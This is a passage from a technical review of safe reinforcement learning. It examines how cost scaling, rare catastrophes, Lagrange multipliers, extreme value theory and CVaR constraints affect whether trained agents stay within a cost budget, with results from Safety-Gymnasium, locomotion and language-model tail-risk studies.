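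A vision-language model was trained on a driving benchmark with a 1% limit on each of three violations: at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Standardising the reward and costs separately gave a better overall score than combining them first, 0.774 against 0.743 on real scenes and 0.516 against 0.436 on harder synthetic ones. The better policy still caused collisions in about 4% of the real scenes and 15% of the synthetic ones, and a yes-or-no cost doesn't measure how serious those collisions were. On school maths problems, where the method rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint, separate standardisation raised the share of correct answers for all three model sizes, from 73% to 89% for the largest.

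Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. They defend it because it makes training more stable.

### Reasons to rescale, and when it is harmless

Training stability is a serious reason to clip or standardise costs. In a batch with raw costs, the catastrophe of 100,000 has 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary episode with a cost of 10, so one sample can determine the whole policy update. The imbalance is even greater for a critic that learns by minimising squared errors. If the critic predicts a cost of 10, an ordinary episode contributes no error and the catastrophe contributes a squared error of about ten billion. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, documentation for a standard interface to training environments, recommends clipping rewards for numerical stability when the designer doesn't control their scale.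 RLinf's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a guide to another training library, advises users not to change its core settings, which include normalised advantages.

Strict scoring can also leave the agent with too little to learn from. Girgis and colleagues trained a model directly on the driving benchmark's score, which drops to zero after any serious violation. The model scored 0.612 on real scenes after this training, down from 0.651 before it.

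A fixed linear scale is harmless if the budget has the same scale. For any constant $k > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[kC] \le kd \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

so the same policies are permitted. Dividing every cost by 25 turns the budget into 1 and the mean of 109.99 into 4.4, and the policy still fails. When Tetteh and Fleming test an agent that can see its remaining budget, they use this scale, starting the balance at 1 and subtracting $c_t/d$ at each step. But if someone divides the costs by 100 and leaves the budget at 25, the mean becomes 1.1 and the policy passes.

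If costs and the budget are both multiplied by a fixed $k$, the multiplier changes from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/k$. With the simple update $\lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)$, the step size must change from $\eta$ to $\eta/k^2$ for training to proceed as before. Dividing costs by 100 therefore requires a step size 10,000 times as large. A designer who leaves the step size unchanged still has the right constraint, but $\lambda$ may barely move during training.

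Scaling the whole policy update is also harmless, because it scales reward and cost by the same factor and so keeps the trade-off between them the same. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides the result by $1 + \lambda$. This limits the size of the update when $\lambda$ is large.

Standardising costs can be harmless if the mean and standard deviation are fixed and the designer standardises the budget with the same values. For the 1,000 episodes, the mean is 109.99 and the standard deviation is about 3,160, so the budget becomes (25 − 109.99)/3,160, or about −0.027. The standardised mean cost is 0, which exceeds this budget, so the policy fails, as it should. If the software recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every batch, the budget has to change too, and it is simpler to compare the mean raw cost with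 25.

Subtracting a fixed mean from each step's cost makes the cost of safe steps negative. If episodes vary in length, an agent can then lower its total cost by adding safe steps to an episode.

Clipping changes nothing if no cost can exceed the cap. Otherwise it discards the part of a cost above the cap, and no adjustment to the budget can restore it, because with a cap of 100, a catastrophe of 1,000 and one of 100,000 both count as 100.

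## Catastrophes missing from the sampled episodes

Nobody can observe the expected cost directly, so training and testing both rely on the average cost of the episodes the agent has run. With raw costs, a catastrophe counts in full toward that average, but only if it happens in one of those episodes.

In the two-route problem, a policy that always takes the risky route has an expected cost of 50, twice the budget. If a designer tests it on 100 episodes, the probability that none contains a catastrophe is $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$, so the measured cost will most likely be zero. One catastrophe would make the measured cost 10,000/100 = 100. The test can never give the true value of 50, because every possible average is a multiple of 100.

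### How many episodes a test needs

If a catastrophe has probability $p$, then $n$ episodes are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

For the half-and-half policy, which the budget permits, $p$ is 0.0025 and the test needs about 1,200 episodes.

| Episodes tested | Chance of no catastrophe, always risky | Chance of no catastrophe, half and half |
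|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 61% | 78% |
| 600 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,200 | 0.2% | 5% |

By Markov's bound, a budget $d$ permits a catastrophe of cost $M$ with a probability of up to $d/M$. At that rate, a test needs about $3M/d$ episodes to have a 95% chance of including one, so for a fixed budget the number of episodes grows in proportion to the cost of the catastrophe. If $d$ were 25 and $M$ were 1,000,000, the test would need 120,000 episodes.

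Measuring the expected cost takes many more episodes than seeing one catastrophe. Under the half-and-half policy, episode cost has a standard deviation of about 500, so the average over 1,200 episodes has a standard error of about 14, more than half the true mean of 25. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 takes about 40,000 episodes.

The error bar from a clean sample is also misleading, because all the costs are zero and the usual formula therefore gives a standard error of zero. A better summary is that after $n$ clean episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For 100 clean episodes this bound is 3%, which allows an expected cost of up to 300. After 1,200 clean episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that the policy is within the budget. But the half-and-half policy, which is also within the budget, would produce 1,200 clean episodes in a row only one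 time in 20.

### The multiplier between catastrophes

The multiplier update uses the same sampled average. After a batch with no catastrophes, $\lambda$ falls by $\eta d$, whatever the true expected cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that $\lambda$ can fall when the policy becomes safely conservative. It also falls just as fast when an unsafe policy happens to avoid catastrophe in the sampled episodes.

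Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.05, the step size is 0.0001 and each batch has 100 episodes. The agent takes the safe route because $\lambda$ is above the critical value of 0.04. Every batch is clean, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.0025 per batch and reaches 0.0375 after five. Even an agent that knew the true cost of the risky route would now switch to it. Each batch on the risky route has a 61% chance of being clean, and each clean one makes that route more attractive. A batch with one catastrophe has an average cost of 100, which raises $\lambda$ by 0.0075, but three clean batches undo that increase.

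If an agent learns costs only from the current batch and that batch contains no catastrophes, neither route appears to have any cost, so the risky route scores 2 higher than the safe one at every $\lambda$. A cost critic can retain what it learned from earlier catastrophes, but further training on batches without catastrophes gradually lowers its estimates.

The multiplier update is still correct on average. Under the half-and-half policy, the large increases after catastrophes balance the small decreases after batches without one, as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero. But they balance only over many catastrophes, and a training run may not contain any. If the catastrophe were a hundred times as costly and a hundred times as rare, the risky route would still have an expected cost of 50, but a run of 10,000 risky episodes would have a 61% chance of containing no catastrophe. In such a run,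 $\lambda$ would fall to zero and the agent would maximise reward without regard to cost.

Some refinements of the multiplier method reduce other problems but not this one. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that the standard update accumulates past errors, which makes the cost and the multiplier oscillate out of step. They damp the oscillation by adding terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. But the error is still computed from sampled costs, so batches without a catastrophe still lower $\lambda$.

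Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, train five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions on which the critics disagree. Disagreement is meant to mark costs for which there is little evidence. However, $\lambda$ also multiplies this penalty, so the penalty disappears when $\lambda$ reaches zero. Critics that have seen only zero costs may also agree with each other, and Hou and colleagues warn that agreement does not show that an action is safe.

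A budget of zero stops $\lambda$ from falling, because a batch with no costs leaves it unchanged and any cost raises it. *ReLOAD* (2023) gives this as a reason why such strict limits rarely make training oscillate. But a zero budget leaves no allowance for minor costs, and a catastrophe still cannot affect $\lambda$ until it happens.

### Averaging over several training runs

Researchers usually train several agents from different random seeds and average the results. Suppose six agents all learn to take the risky route every time, and a researcher tests each one on ten episodes. There is a 74% chance that all 60 episodes pass without a catastrophe. The average cost and the spread between agents are then both zero, so the result looks safe and reproducible, even though averaging adds no information about an event that none of the episodes contained.

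More runs help only by adding episodes. The chance that ten agents tested on 100 episodes each would all avoid a catastrophe is 0.7%. But agents trained from different seeds can behave very differently, so episodes without a catastrophe from one agent are weak evidence about another. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents trained with a multiplier to control a simulated pendulum had an average final violation rate of 43%, with a spread of 49 percentage points between seeds. If the simulator leaves out whatever causes the catastrophe, more runs will not reveal it.

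### Searching for failures

In random testing, nearly all episodes involve situations the agent handles well. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead searched for starting conditions in which an agent was likely to fail. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding one failure, which is more than the agent's entire training had taken.

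Learning which starting conditions are dangerous normally requires many examples of failure. Uesato and colleagues got these from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
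3. Draw 1,000 possible starting conditions for the car, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

This finds failures quickly, but the share of failures among deliberately difficult starts is a poor guide to the failure rate in normal use. To estimate that rate, they used importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then gives each one less weight. Suppose a tester could raise the catastrophe probability of the risky route from 0.005 to 0.5. Each catastrophe would then have a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. A hundred episodes would contain about 50 catastrophes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.01/100 = 0.005. The standard error would be about 10% of the true value, compared with 141% for 100 ordinary episodes.

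The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure and the number needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

| | Random testing | Using the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car: first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car: failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those versions. The failure predictor helped select one that was more than three times as reliable as a random choice among the 36. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the final version was not the best. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to failures being so rare that the agent had little information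 about how to prevent them. They also note that methods for constrained problems mostly deal with frequent costs.

The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier versions' failures. If it has a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the relevant starting conditions as safe, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. The tester must also be able to control something that affects the risk. If one risky trip in 200 ends in catastrophe purely by chance, no starting condition will make each risky trip more dangerous, although the tester can make the agent take the risky route every time.

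### Estimating extreme costs from smaller ones

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates rare, very large values from more common, moderately large ones. An engineer might use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river levels. Its peaks-over-threshold method looks only at values above a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions, these excesses approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises, the generalised Pareto distribution:

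$$\mathbb{P}(C > u + y \mid C > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The scale $\sigma$ reflects the typical size of the excesses. A higher shape $\xi$ makes the probability of larger excesses fall more slowly, so extreme costs are more likely.

Suppose 2,000 episodes include 100 that cost more than 50, and the fit gives $\sigma = 20$ and $\xi = 0.5$. The estimated probability of a cost above 10,000 is then

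$$0.05 \times \Big(1 + \frac{0.5 \times 9{,}950}{20}\Big)^{-2} \approx 0.0000008,$$

or about one episode in 1.2 million. If $\xi$ were 0.25, the estimate would be one in five billion. With only 100 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.15, so the data can barely distinguish these two values.

The method also assumes that the unobserved part of the tail continues the pattern of the observed part. This may be reasonable if large costs are bigger versions of moderate ones, as with floods, but it fails if a catastrophe has a separate cause. A robot's speeding record may not help estimate the chance that its battery explodes. In the two-route problem, a clean sample contains only zeros, so there is nothing to fit. The theorem does not help, because it applies only above a high enough threshold. If no episode costs between 100 and 10,000, that threshold lies beyond all the clean data.

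In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) used this method to train policies that minimise CVaR. In one experiment, this was the average cost of the worst 0.2% of episodes. Each update used 2,000 episodes, so only four fell in that group. Their method fitted the tail using the episodes above an automatically chosen threshold between the 79th and 98th percentiles, which gave it 40 to 420 episodes. It approached the best policy faster than a method that averaged the four worst episodes, especially when the tail was heavy. But the costs in this experiment followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, which is the most favourable case for their method.

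They also tested a more realistic problem, in which a bank has sold a stock option and must decide how much of a particular risk to hedge. The aim was to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, which is a single path when each update uses 1,000 simulated price paths. The extreme-value method again had lower errors than ordinary averaging, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths than with 10,000. Neither method converged to the best hedge, which they had found separately by brute force.

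The policies in both experiments had only one adjustable number because the method needs a new set of episodes for each parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this restriction and trained neural networks to hedge. The networks behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios. When no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the method uses ordinary averaging instead. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that an acceptable fit does not prove that the tail has the assumed shape.

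Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the theory to an expected-cost budget by adding a safety margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + q \le d .$$

Here $q$ is a high percentile of the amount by which costs exceed their mean, taken from a fitted generalised Pareto distribution. If $q$ is 10 and the budget is 25, the mean cost must stay below 15. The margin $q$ grows when the observed tail gets longer. But the theory behind this distribution applies to excesses over a high threshold, and the mean is a low one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not clearly separate from ordinary ones.

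They tested the method on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, using six training runs of ten million steps for each task. The tail fit used about 20 samples. High costs became rarer as training progressed, so they added reweighted samples from earlier policies, which made the fit more stable. They report zero constraint violations once the policy was within the limit, but their evidence is curves of average cost, which do not show individual episodes. The method would also add no margin if a batch from the two-route problem contained no catastrophes.

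### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the model will behave at that larger scale, even when every test answer is harmless. They can do this because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. A query that produced a refusal may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and they can use that probability in their estimate even though the episode's cost was zero.

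One forecasting method measures the probability $p$ of the harmful behaviour for each test query and converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the highest score is about −2.5 in 100 queries and −2 in 1,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.0005% and 0.06%. The line then predicts a highest score of −1 in 100,000 queries, which means the most dangerous query would have a 6.6% chance of producing the harmful behaviour.

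Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, far less than the step from thousands of queries to billions. The line depends on only ten values, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

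They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This is doubtful when users seek harmful answers, because they can adapt their queries to what works.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that sampling one answer per query can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times. Taking more samples could also change which of two models looked safer.

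Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. It matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Altering the model requires access to its internals, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this case.

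Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. They better predicted the average and worst-case risk on new queries by applying extreme value theory to estimates from many queries.

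## Trained agents in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator

A test of 100 episodes will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 1,000, but it can measure the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained Safety-Gymnasium agent for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is also at most 25.

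The first experiment tested five standard algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a cost multiplier to well-known methods for maximising reward. CPO (constrained policy optimization) and FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimization in policy space) limit expected cost with different policy updates. The agent was a simple robot that can turn and drive. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 it has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and in PointButton1 it has to press the right button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. The layout changed with every episode.

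| Algorithm and task | Agents | Return | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | Share of cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
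| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

All nine results had tail costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, and eight also exceeded the budget on average. The three algorithms with the highest returns on PointGoal1 had mean costs of about twice the budget, and their episodes outside the worst tenth still had a mean cost of about 40. Most of the table therefore shows training that failed to meet its constraint, which is a different problem from a constraint that permits high tail costs.

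How closely an algorithm keeps to the mean budget also depends on who trains it. Using the same budget as Tetteh and Fleming, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, 2026) report a mean cost of 20 and a return of 15 for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming found a mean cost of 48 and a return of 25. On HalfCheetah, a running task, Keswani et al. report a mean cost of 7, while Tetteh and Fleming found 308.

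### How large a tail the mean budget permits

Let $m$ be the average cost of the episodes outside the worst tenth. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 0.1\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) + 0.9\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 10\,\mathbb{E}[C],$$

because $m$ cannot be negative. Keswani and colleagues prove the general version, in which the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$. A policy that meets a mean budget of 25 can therefore have a tail cost of at most 250, and it reaches that figure only if nine tenths of its episodes cost nothing. The highest ratio in the table, 18.2 times the budget, would be impossible for a policy within the mean budget.

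CPO on PointGoal1 is the only result in the table that meets the mean budget. Its mean cost was 19 and its tail cost was 139, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost.

A later experiment on PointPush1, a pushing task, gave an even more uneven distribution. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled from existing components, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. Their reported ratio of 10.2 is above the maximum of 10, which must be due to rounding. A tail cost that rounds to 204 implies a mean of at least 20.35, which rounds to 20. Practically all the cost was therefore in the worst tenth of episodes, and the rest averaged less than 0.2 unsafe steps each.

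These figures are averages over three agents, whose tail costs had a standard deviation of 139. With that average and spread, the largest of the three tail costs must be at least 300, so at least one agent had a mean cost of 30 or more and broke the mean budget. SAC-Lagrangian on the same task is a clearer example, with a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76 (standard deviation 18). By a similar calculation, all three of its agents met the mean budget and had tail costs of about 50 or more.

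None of these policies performed its task well. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, and both PointPush1 results had returns of about zero. In the two-route problem, the agent accepted a small chance of catastrophe for extra reward. Here the agents had bad episodes but gained little from them. The results therefore show that a policy can meet a budget on mean cost and still have some very bad episodes, but they don't show that the pursuit of reward caused those episodes.

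### A mean budget with a worse tail than no budget

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a simpler setting in *WCSAC*. They trained agents in the older Safety Gym with a cost limit of 15. The agent started each episode at a random position, but the goal and the hazard stayed in the same place. The results below come from 300 test episodes per method, 100 for each of three seeds.

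| Method | Return | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no cost limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was a third lower than that of the agent that ignored costs, but its tail cost was two and a half times as high. It met the limit because most of its episodes were safe, but a few were much worse than a typical episode of the unconstrained agent, which took the shortest path to the goal. WCSAC with $\alpha = 0.9$ earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian with lower mean and tail costs, so SAC-Lagrangian was not making the best use of its budget.

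WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) was an early attempt to limit the tail directly. One network predicts the mean $Q$ of the future cost and another its variance $V$. The method treats the future cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula for its CVaR:

$$Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The multiplier then responds to this estimate instead of the mean. Only the version with $\alpha = 0.1$ brought the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the six.

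The normal distribution fits poorly when a few episodes have very high costs, which is the case that matters most here. If nine tenths of episodes have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 250, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 75, so the formula gives a tail cost of about 157 instead of 250. A policy could therefore satisfy a limit on its estimated tail cost while its actual tail cost was well above that limit.

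### Four stricter kinds of constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within the budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 without losing the return. They used 38 training runs from four families of methods:

- Thirteen runs used a critic that predicts whether the agent is heading for a violation. In the version with a gate, the agent maximises reward where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and elsewhere it only tries to avoid the violation.
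- Four runs used the method of Sootla and colleagues, which makes the remaining budget part of the state.
- Twelve runs updated the multiplier from the tail of the last ten training episodes, using either $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ or the mean plus some number of standard deviations. The critic still predicted only the mean cost. With ten episodes, $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is simply the cost of the worst one, so this is a noisy signal.
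- Nine runs used a critic that predicts 32 points of the cost distribution for each action, and penalised actions according to the highest of these.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings that kept the multiplier close to zero earned a high return, and those settings had mean costs far above the budget. On PointButton1, where the tests covered only the last two families, return was near zero at every setting and the tail cost was between 200 and 420.

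Tetteh and Fleming cautiously suggest that the hazards lie where the agent needs to go, so a penalty for entering them also discourages the agent from doing its task. This would explain the lost return better than it explains the remaining cost, since an agent that had given up on the goal could still be expected to avoid hazards. Some agents may be unable to get out of a hazard. Yang and colleagues saw that, early in training, an agent that entered the hazard sometimes never left it.

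Each setting had only one training run, so an unlucky seed could have caused any one of the failures. Bad seeds are unlikely to have caused all of them, but every method also trained for at most a million steps, which may have been too few. The failures therefore don't prove that no safe policy with a high return exists.

### Safe tails in locomotion

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where the cost is the number of steps the agent spends speeding. Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, which has several critics for reward and several for the distribution of cost. During training, OQ-SAC tries actions that might earn more reward or incur less cost than the critics' average estimates. It also penalises the highest quarter of the predicted costs. The table gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$, with the return in brackets.

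| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 (2,868) | 597 (3,255) | 581 (3,146) |
| Hopper | 1.0 (877) | 97 (1,164) | 18 (517) |
| Ant | 0.9 (2,656) | 6.1 (2,909) | 15 (171) |
| Walker2d | 10.7 (1,617) | 6.8 (1,273) | 54 (551) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for the first three tasks and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the remaining agent had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean cost, was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d.

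OQ-SAC also did not need its tail penalty to be tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On both tasks, a version that penalised the mean predicted cost was tail-safe on every seed, as was a version without the special exploration. On Hopper, penalising the mean also gave a higher return (1,246 instead of 877). All of these versions used a fixed multiplier chosen separately for each task, so they did not adjust the penalty to meet a budget. An automatic multiplier, tried once on Ant, ended with a return of −628, compared with 2,656 for the fixed one.

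Lowering the budget also made ordinary Lagrangian methods tail-safe in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a mean budget of 10, and its return was 1,693. Both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah at any of the three budgets tested. Each of these results comes from a single seed.

Limiting the mean cost can be enough because the mean puts a ceiling on CVaR. If the mean is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than 25, whatever the distribution. OQ-SAC's mean cost was below 2.5 on all four locomotion tasks. SAC-Lagrangian's large tail on HalfCheetah came with a mean of 308, so its high costs were not confined to a few bad episodes. On these tasks, an agent could reduce its mean cost almost to zero and still earn a good return, and that low mean was enough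 to keep the tail safe.

Methods that target tail cost were not always better. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests with a fixed multiplier of 5, WCSAC kept its tail cost within the limit on HalfCheetah and Ant, although its return on Ant was −683. It exceeded the limit on Walker2d, with a tail cost of 34, and on Hopper, with a tail cost of 180. A different multiplier might have given better results.

### When the tail can be controlled

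Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They ran some of the OQ-SAC agents for another 200 episodes each. Every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within the budget, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

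By definition, a tail-safe policy must keep more than 90% of its episodes within the budget of 25, because if a tenth or more exceeded it, the average cost of the worst tenth would too. The open question is why agents can do this and still earn a high return on some tasks but not on others. In locomotion, a robot can avoid all cost by running just below the speed threshold, regardless of its surroundings. A navigating robot may face a layout where the direct route to the goal crosses a hazard.

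To test the effect of hazards within a single task, one experiment changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and kept everything else the same, including the seed and a fixed multiplier of 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
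| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The tail cost rises with the number of hazards, except at two hazards. But safe episodes with a high return were possible with one, four and eight hazards, and the policy was not tail-safe in any of these cases. It came close with one hazard, where 90% of episodes were within the budget. A higher multiplier might have made it tail-safe, but this experiment did not include one.

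The agent with two hazards had the highest share of safe episodes, but its tail cost was still 116. Only six of its 100 episodes exceeded the budget, so those six must have had an average cost of at least 177. It also earned no reward. A chance constraint that allowed 10% of episodes to exceed a cost of 25 would accept this policy and reject the one with four hazards, whose worst episodes had lower costs.

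This comparison used only one seed per setting, so it can't show that the number of hazards causes the difference. The main experiments also can't separate the effect of hazards from the effect of task type, because the tail was controllable in all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

### Navigation with a milder limit on the tail

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced ORAC, the method from which Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents per method on modified versions of two navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400-step episodes and a cost budget of 10. Some agents had to keep the average cost of their worst quarter of episodes within this budget.

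| | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 mean | PointGoal1 $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}$ | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 mean | PointButton1 $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst quarter from 31 to 10 and lost only about 7% of the return. An agent can therefore sometimes limit its worst costs without losing much return, even with hazards near the goal. On PointButton1, ORAC slightly exceeded the cost limit and lost more of the return.

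The worst quarter is a milder test than the worst tenth, because an average at the budget of 10 over the worst quarter allows an average of up to 25 over the worst tenth. The tasks also differed, and McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps, whereas Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million. Any of these differences could explain why one study succeeded and the other did not. The standard deviation between ORAC's ten agents on PointGoal1 was 2.9, so some of them must also have been over the limit.

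McCarthy and colleagues argue that too much caution can stop an agent from discovering a good safe policy. They demonstrate this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. Its expected cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, within the budget of 5, and it earns more reward because it is shorter. SAC-Lagrangian learned to take the short route on all ten seeds.

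With a limit on the worst 5% of episodes, the agent should take the long route, because the worst episodes on the short route have a cost of 20. WCSAC found the long route on only six of ten seeds, and the other four agents took neither route to the goal. ORAC, which explores actions whose cost is uncertain instead of avoiding them, found it on all ten. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, the success rates fell to 30% for WCSAC and 80% for ORAC. A stricter constraint can therefore lead to a useless policy even when a good one exists. This is another reason why the failures on PointGoal1 don't prove that costs in its worst episodes are uncontrollable.

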